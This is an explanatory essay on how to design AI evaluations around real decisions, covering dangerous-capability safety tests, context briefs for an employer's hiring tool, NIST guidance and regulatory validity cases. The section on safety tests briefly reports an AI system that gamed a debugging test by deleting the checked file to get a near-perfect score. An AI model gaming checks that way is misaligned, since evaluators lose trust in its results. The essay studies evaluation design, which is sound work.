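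Liu and colleagues adapted the method to AI benchmarks in 2024. They divide the design into five parts: the capability to measure, the test items, the way a model is prepared for the test, the selection of items for the final benchmark, and the scoring. Designers should describe, justify and support their choice for each part. Preparation is a separate part because a model's score can depend heavily on the prompt or on extra training. Liu and colleagues applied the scheme to three benchmarks, including HELM, and found common design and documentation habits that could threaten validity.

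Both versions start from a claim, so a designer can follow every step and still produce a sound measurement that nobody needs.

### Safety tests that start from a decision

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), from the safety evaluation company Pattern Labs, describes a four-step method that starts with the decision the evaluation will inform. The designer establishes what the decision is and who will make it, describes the threat, identifies the capabilities that would make the threat much worse, and sets the level at which each capability becomes dangerous.

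In the main example, an official has to decide whether to allow deployment of an AI system that might help software developers without security expertise attack critical infrastructure.

| Step | Choice in the example | What the choice leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Experts will interpret the results and decide whether to allow deployment, for one jurisdiction over the next year | Automatic verdicts, and risks elsewhere or later |
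| Threat model | Developers who work for infrastructure operators misuse their position | Outside attackers, and any kind of infrastructure the jurisdiction doesn't have |
| Critical capability | Spreading an intrusion from one computer to others on the same network | General programming and knowledge of the target, which these developers already have |
| Threshold | The system produces code that does this and causes damage in 10% of attempts | Arguments after the test about what counts as dangerous |

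Each choice limits the options for the next. If the official had worried about outsiders, the ability to gather information about a target might have been critical, and the designers would have needed a different test.

Gekker and colleagues want a threshold that evaluators can measure fairly easily, that corresponds closely to the threat, and that experts can apply without disagreeing about whether a model has crossed it. They accept that experts will argue about where to set the threshold, but want them to have that argument before anyone sees the results. The word "many" in OpenAI's Critical threshold is a weakness by this standard, because two experts could disagree about whether the same successful attacks are enough to count as "many".

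Designers who set the threshold at a 10% success rate still have to decide how many attempts to run. If a model fails 29 times out of 29, they can rule out a success rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence. But a model with a true rate of 5%, half the threshold, would fail all 29 attempts only 23% of the time. With 200 attempts and up to 12 successes allowed, the designers would have about the same protection against clearing a dangerous model, and the 5% model would pass about 80% of the time.

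The example also gives no reason for choosing 10%. A developer with a 5% chance per attempt and 14 independent attempts would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. But a failed attempt might alert the operator, so the threat model should include how many attempts an insider can expect to make.

The choice of scoring rule also depends on the threat. A model that completes 90% of a process but fails at the last step scores zero on a pass-or-fail test. That is appropriate if the concern is a model acting alone. If the concern is a person using the model's help, scoring each step separately is more informative, because the person may be able to do the rest. Gekker and colleagues make this point, but their example doesn't quite follow it. The threat is a developer with an AI assistant, yet the 10% counts only code that achieves the whole result. A model that always left one easy step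 unfinished would therefore score zero but could still be dangerous.

Some design problems have no complete solution. For example, evaluators may want to test whether a model can discover unknown software flaws. If they use a known flaw, the model may remember it from training or find it online. Cutting off internet access prevents the model from searching, but the test then no longer resembles a real attack, because real attackers are online. Writing a new task with a new flaw avoids both problems until someone publishes the task.

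Designers also need to check that a model can't pass in an easier way than they intended. In one debugging test, the score depended on matching the contents of a file, and an AI system got a nearly perfect score by deleting the file and outputting nothing. A borrowed test can also measure the wrong skill. Several evaluators have used challenges from a student security competition, but some of those are general computer science puzzles, such as finding a route through a maze, so solving them doesn't show that a model has a dangerous capability.

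Gekker and colleagues recommend that a set of tests cover different versions of the capability, vary in difficulty, and overlap somewhat so that one lucky or unlucky result doesn't determine the conclusion. They also ask designers to specify which kind of risk they are measuring. Absolute risk is what the system could cause directly, marginal risk is the increase over what people can already do with other tools, and residual risk is what remains if the safeguards work. A committee deciding whether a model needs safeguards would look at absolute or marginal risk. A committee deciding whether its safeguards are good enough would look at residual risk, which a test of the model without safeguards can't measure.

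### From an organization's worries to a brief

An organization that wants to use AI in its own work usually starts from something vaguer than a threat. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) propose a step before choosing tests, called context specification, that turns the worries of managers, staff and affected people into things someone can observe.

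The team begins by collecting documents and talking to the people involved. A language model can summarize policies and suggest topics, but staff usually have to explain the informal workarounds and time pressures. The team then groups the concerns under named constructs, describes how the system could cause each outcome, and lists the evidence that would show whether it does.

One example is a publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees that recruits Rail Operations Controllers across 20 regions. It plans to use an outside company's tool that ranks applicants and predicts their success in the job. The tool includes a chatbot that recruiters can ask about candidates. Managers wonder whether the tool saves time or creates rework (productivity), whether staff will lose skills by relying on it (over-reliance), whether it shifts blame to frontline workers (accountability), and who benefits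 and who takes on new risks (fairness). The process ends with a document called the Context Brief.

| Part of the brief | Sample entry for the rail operator |
|---|---|
| People involved | Recruiters, the hiring manager and a representative from operations |
| Points of decision | The tool ranks candidates, and recruiters accept, override or escalate the ranking. They use the chatbot for borderline or surprising candidates and in hiring meetings |
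| Constraints and norms | Many applications, little time, little insight into how the tool works, and a growing habit of trusting the top of the list |
| How harm could arise | Recruiters rely too much on rankings under pressure, the chatbot's summary shapes their view of a candidate, or the tool's criteria miss skill in handling disruption |
| Evidence needed | How often recruiters override the ranking and in which direction, whether they read the summary or the application first, whether anyone records overrides, and how the shortlisted skills compare with industry norms |

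The entries on how harm could arise are the most useful because they determine what kind of test is needed. The operator can check on a computer whether the tool's scores change when only an applicant's name changes. But to learn whether tired recruiters stop questioning the ranking, the operator has to observe them at work.

The sample brief leaves out the applicants, although they appear earlier among the affected groups. They might have asked for evidence about good candidates whom the tool ranked too low for a recruiter to notice. The brief also doesn't include a result that would make the operator drop the tool. Holmes and colleagues intend this, since they want the brief to inform the choice of tests and metrics rather than replace it. The operator therefore still has to do most of Gekker's last step.

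The operator could complete the evaluation by giving recruiters old applications with some deliberate mistakes in the ranking, so that the test affects no real hiring decisions. Suppose it moves 120 strong candidates to the bottom of their lists and divides them equally between two groups of recruiters. Recruiters who see no ranking shortlist 45 of their 60, and recruiters who see the ranking shortlist 24 of theirs. The difference is 35 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 18 to 52 if the cases are independent. If the operator had decided in advance to keep the tool only if it lowered the shortlisting rate by fewer than 10 points, it would now drop the tool. Recruiters would also need to work under their usual time pressure, or the test would miss the problem identified in the brief.

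The rail operator is hypothetical, and Holmes and colleagues call for trials in real organizations with real deadlines and budgets. They warn that many organizations lack the expertise to run the process and that internal documents are often incomplete. Office politics can also limit what people are willing to put in the brief, so a recruiter may not mention that she reads only the first ten names.

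### Sharing the cost of tests with people

Few employers could afford to run such experiments for every tool they buy. Context specification is part of the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), a project at Virginia State University that aims to run large tests with people on behalf of many organizations.

Schwartz and Waters describe two components, a "testing sandbox" and a "metrics hub". In the sandbox, remote participants carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI products and report what they did, including when they ignored the AI or gave up on it. Scripted chatbot sessions run through the same scenarios, and comparing them with the participants' sessions shows what human behaviour adds. People's observations and a judge model provide parallel scores. The hub turns the records into indicators of use, patterns of work, access for different groups, signs of harm,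 value to the organization and longer-term social effects.

The white paper gives no results or exact formulas for its indicators, so it can't show whether they predict what happens at a sponsor's own offices. The stand-in tasks are a likely weak point. They protect sponsors' data, but a paid participant reviewing made-up applications may not feel the pressure that makes a recruiter trust the top of the list. FRAME plans to recruit specialists such as nurses and civil servants, which would add relevant knowledge but not necessarily recreate that pressure.

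Sponsors pay for trials and can choose the questions, but FRAME says they have no control over methods, analysis or publication. That protects the results of each trial from their influence, though the published trials as a whole will still reflect what sponsors wanted to ask.

### NIST's draft and the international network

Official guidance has so far concentrated on running tests well. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced NIST AI 800-2, which gives voluntary guidance on testing language models with automated benchmarks. The agency released it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March.

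The first part of NIST's draft covers defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, the second covers running the evaluation, and the third covers analysing and reporting the results. As in evidence-centred design, the evaluator starts by defining objectives, but then chooses among tests instead of designing a task to fit the decision. NIST considers automated benchmarks particularly useful to organizations short of time, expertise or money, but acknowledges that these benchmarks can't meet every objective.

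Researchers at Princeton University told NIST that accuracy is not enough as an objective and asked it to treat reliability as equally important. Reliability matters to the housing agency because officers can take over the questions a chatbot gets wrong only if the chatbot gets the same ones wrong each time.

NIST said it expected to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) seeks comment on another draft, about measuring how much AI helps people with a task. This measurement is closer to what a buyer or a safety committee wants to know than the score of a model working alone.

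AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the international network of government evaluators, whose members include the European Union, Japan, Kenya and the United States, completed its first best practice guidance in July. This guidance is narrower and does not cover how evaluators should build their own tests or how to interpret the results (NAAIMES, 2026). It also excludes tests of safeguards and of AI agents, although many of its practices apply to agents too. An official who follows the guidance would still have to work out what to test and what the score means for the decision.

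### A validity case for regulators

In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) start with a person who loses a job or a benefit because of what an AI system inferred about them. They propose that institutions prepare a "validity case" for each such inference. It would be a legal counterpart to Kane's validity argument, with consequences when the argument fails.

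The institution using an AI system has to explain what claim supports its decision, whether it has interpreted the data correctly, what could undermine the inference, and why the evidence applies to the people and setting involved. It also has to state how far it may rely on the claim, who will respond to challenges, and what events would make it stop. Developers supply evidence about the system's abilities and limits, and the institution has to justify the local use. An assessor reaches one of four findings.

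| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning or measure | Reformulate or withdraw it before relying on it |
| The claim is meaningful but the evidence is too weak | Get more evidence, narrow the use or hold off |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Allow only that use, with monitoring |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails | Suspend the use and reconsider past decisions |

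In an example from Mukundan and colleagues, an employer wants to reject applicants automatically if a model predicts that they will leave within a year. The model did well on past employees, and managers describe a low score as a sign of poor diligence. Mukundan and colleagues separate the employer's case into three claims: that the model predicts who will stay, that low scorers lack diligence, and that rejecting them improves recruitment. The evidence supports only the first claim, and only for people the employer hired under its old process. The assessor would make the employer withdraw the claim about diligence, including in the reasons it gives applicants, and hold off on automatic rejection until it had evidence about all applicants and about the effects of the policy.

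A standard formula shows why accurate prediction doesn't justify the claim about character. Suppose an outcome Y depends on two things, X₁ and X₂, with true coefficients β₁ and β₂. An analyst who leaves out X₂ will estimate the coefficient on X₁ as

b₁ = β₁ + β₂ × Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁).

For example, suppose Y is a student's university grades, X₁ is their entrance test score and X₂ is the quality of their school, each with a standard deviation of 1. If β₁ is 0.3, β₂ is 0.4 and the correlation between test scores and school quality is 0.5, then b₁ is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.5. The test still helps predict grades, but two fifths of its apparent effect comes from school quality. A university that treated a low score as a lack of ability would therefore penalize some students for their schools.

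Under Mukundan and colleagues' approach, an assessor who can't tell which of several explanations for the evidence is correct asks whether the proposed action would be justified under each of them. For example, a university could offer extra teaching to applicants with low scores whether the cause was low ability or poor schooling, but it couldn't justify rejecting them as incapable of learning, because poor schooling might explain their scores.

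The proposal bases the duty to justify inferences on a 2017 Indian Supreme Court judgment that recognized privacy as a fundamental right, and it builds on provisions of the EU AI Act and NIST's voluntary guidance. The claim that a right to privacy creates this duty is the proposal's own argument, and a court could reject it. Regulators in other countries could still adopt the procedure through procurement rules or existing approvals.

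### How much evidence to require

The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 ties the strength of evidence needed for an AI model to the model's risk. A validity case has no general rule for how strong the evidence should be. The guidance covers models that help show that a drug is safe, effective or well made. It has the company define the question and the model's exact role in answering it, then assess the model's risk by its influence and consequence. Influence is how much the model's output counts compared with other evidence, and consequence is how much harm a wrong decision would do. The company plans tests to suit that risk, carries them out, documents the results and judges whether the model is adequate for the role.

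In one of the agency's examples, a model alone would determine which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. The model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high, so the company would need strong evidence. If the evidence fell short, the company could collect more, improve the model, add safeguards, or reduce the model's influence by basing the decision on other evidence too.

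The housing agency could use the same two scales.

| | A wrong answer costs little | A wrong answer costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| An officer decides, using the chatbot's draft | Office hours: a quick check by hand | Appeals: a test on appeal cases that includes the officers' review |
| The chatbot's reply is final | Office hours: a few hundred archive questions | Appeals: a trial with tenants, then continued monitoring |

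This is more helpful than a single standard for "high-risk" chatbots because the agency can either test more or rely on the chatbot less. The logic is consistent with the value-of-information calculation, in which a larger loss lowers the decision threshold. Neither scale has units, though, so two officials could still disagree about how many appeal cases are enough.

Influence is also easy to underestimate. Under the rail operator's procedure, recruiters make every decision, but if they habitually trust the top of the list, the tool has more influence than the procedure suggests. An organization that claims low influence because a person reviews the output should therefore have to show how often that person changes it.

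### Do these methods improve decisions?

Direct evidence that these approaches work is missing. Gekker and colleagues write that experimental validation of their guidelines "would be valuable future work". Mukundan and colleagues say that the validity case needs to be tested empirically, and that producing more documents wouldn't show that it works. Testing organizations have used evidence-centred design to build large exams, so it is practical for them, but this doesn't show that people make better decisions with the results.

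The Oxford medical trial gives indirect evidence for one part of the approach, choosing tests that include users. Tests of the models alone failed to predict how well people would do when using them, so a designer who had started with the patient's decision and studied whole conversations would probably have learned more. The trial doesn't show that a four-step procedure or a Context Brief leads people to choose such tests, since a sensible evaluator might choose them anyway.

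Researchers could test whether a method improves decisions by randomly assigning committees to plan an evaluation with it or in their usual way. If 60% of committees normally made the better choice and 75% did so with the method, the study would need about 150 committees in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using past cases with known outcomes would make the study quicker. A much smaller first step would be to give two teams the same system and method and see whether they design similar tests. If they don't, the result depends more on the team than on the method.

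Even without such studies, writing down the decision and the threshold first is worth doing, because it takes little effort and makes it harder for a committee to adjust the standard after seeing a result it dislikes. The case for the longer procedures is weaker, because an organization's only evaluator could spend her month on a brief and have no time left for the test.

### Tailored tests and general benchmarks

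The main objection to designing a test around one decision is that it costs more and the results are hard to compare with those of other tests. If ten housing agencies each write their own test, none of them can use the others' scores, and a vendor selling to all ten has to put its system through ten tests.

Cronbach and Gleser's formula shows roughly when a tailored test is worth its cost. With ten chatbots to choose from, a general benchmark with a validity coefficient of 0.25 is worth £38,500 to the agency, as before, and a tailored test with a coefficient of 0.5 would be worth £77,000. The agency should write the tailored test if it costs less than the extra £38,500. For a small agency with a tenth as much at stake, the limit is £3,850, which might not cover the officers' time. The 0.5 is also a guess until somebody has compared the test's scores with results, and a badly designed tailored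 test could predict less well than a good general one.

Ten small agencies could pool £38,500 for one shared test, if it suited them all. Using common questions would also let them compare results, and each agency could add questions about its local rules. The common set has to be fairly large. With 100 shared questions, a score of 84% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so agencies could tell a poor chatbot from a good one but not rank two good ones.

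Public bodies have begun to share some of this work. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a program, announced in July 2026, in which an organization submits its own data and tasks and NIST measures how leading models perform on them. NIST keeps the data away from developers and uses the same metrics for every model. The first tests cover models that handle images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The program would make a tailored test cheaper and its scores comparable across models. However, it tests only models, and the housing agency is buying a product that a vendor has built around a model.

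A partnership between NIST and the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, ties evaluation more closely to federal agencies' decisions about whether to deploy an AI system. According to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, NIST's AI centre will help choose and interpret benchmarks and carry out hands-on tests in real federal workflows. The partners also plan to produce guidelines and checklists for other agencies.

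General benchmarks are still useful for supporting narrower claims. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers acknowledge the limits of reusing datasets, and people who use old scores should do the same. A published reading comprehension score can't show that a chatbot will handle appeals, but a very low one is a good reason not to spend money testing the chatbot further. Screening this way costs almost nothing because the benchmark already exists.

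The two kinds of test therefore suit different stages of a purchase. The agency could use public benchmarks to reduce twenty chatbots to four, and run its conversations about lodgers and appeals only on those. If a tailored test costs £2,000 per chatbot, this saves £32,000. However, the best chatbot for tenants might have a mediocre benchmark score and never reach the second stage. The agency can reduce that risk by setting a low bar at the first stage and by letting through one or two chatbots that failed it, to check whether the benchmark screens out chatbots that tenants would like.
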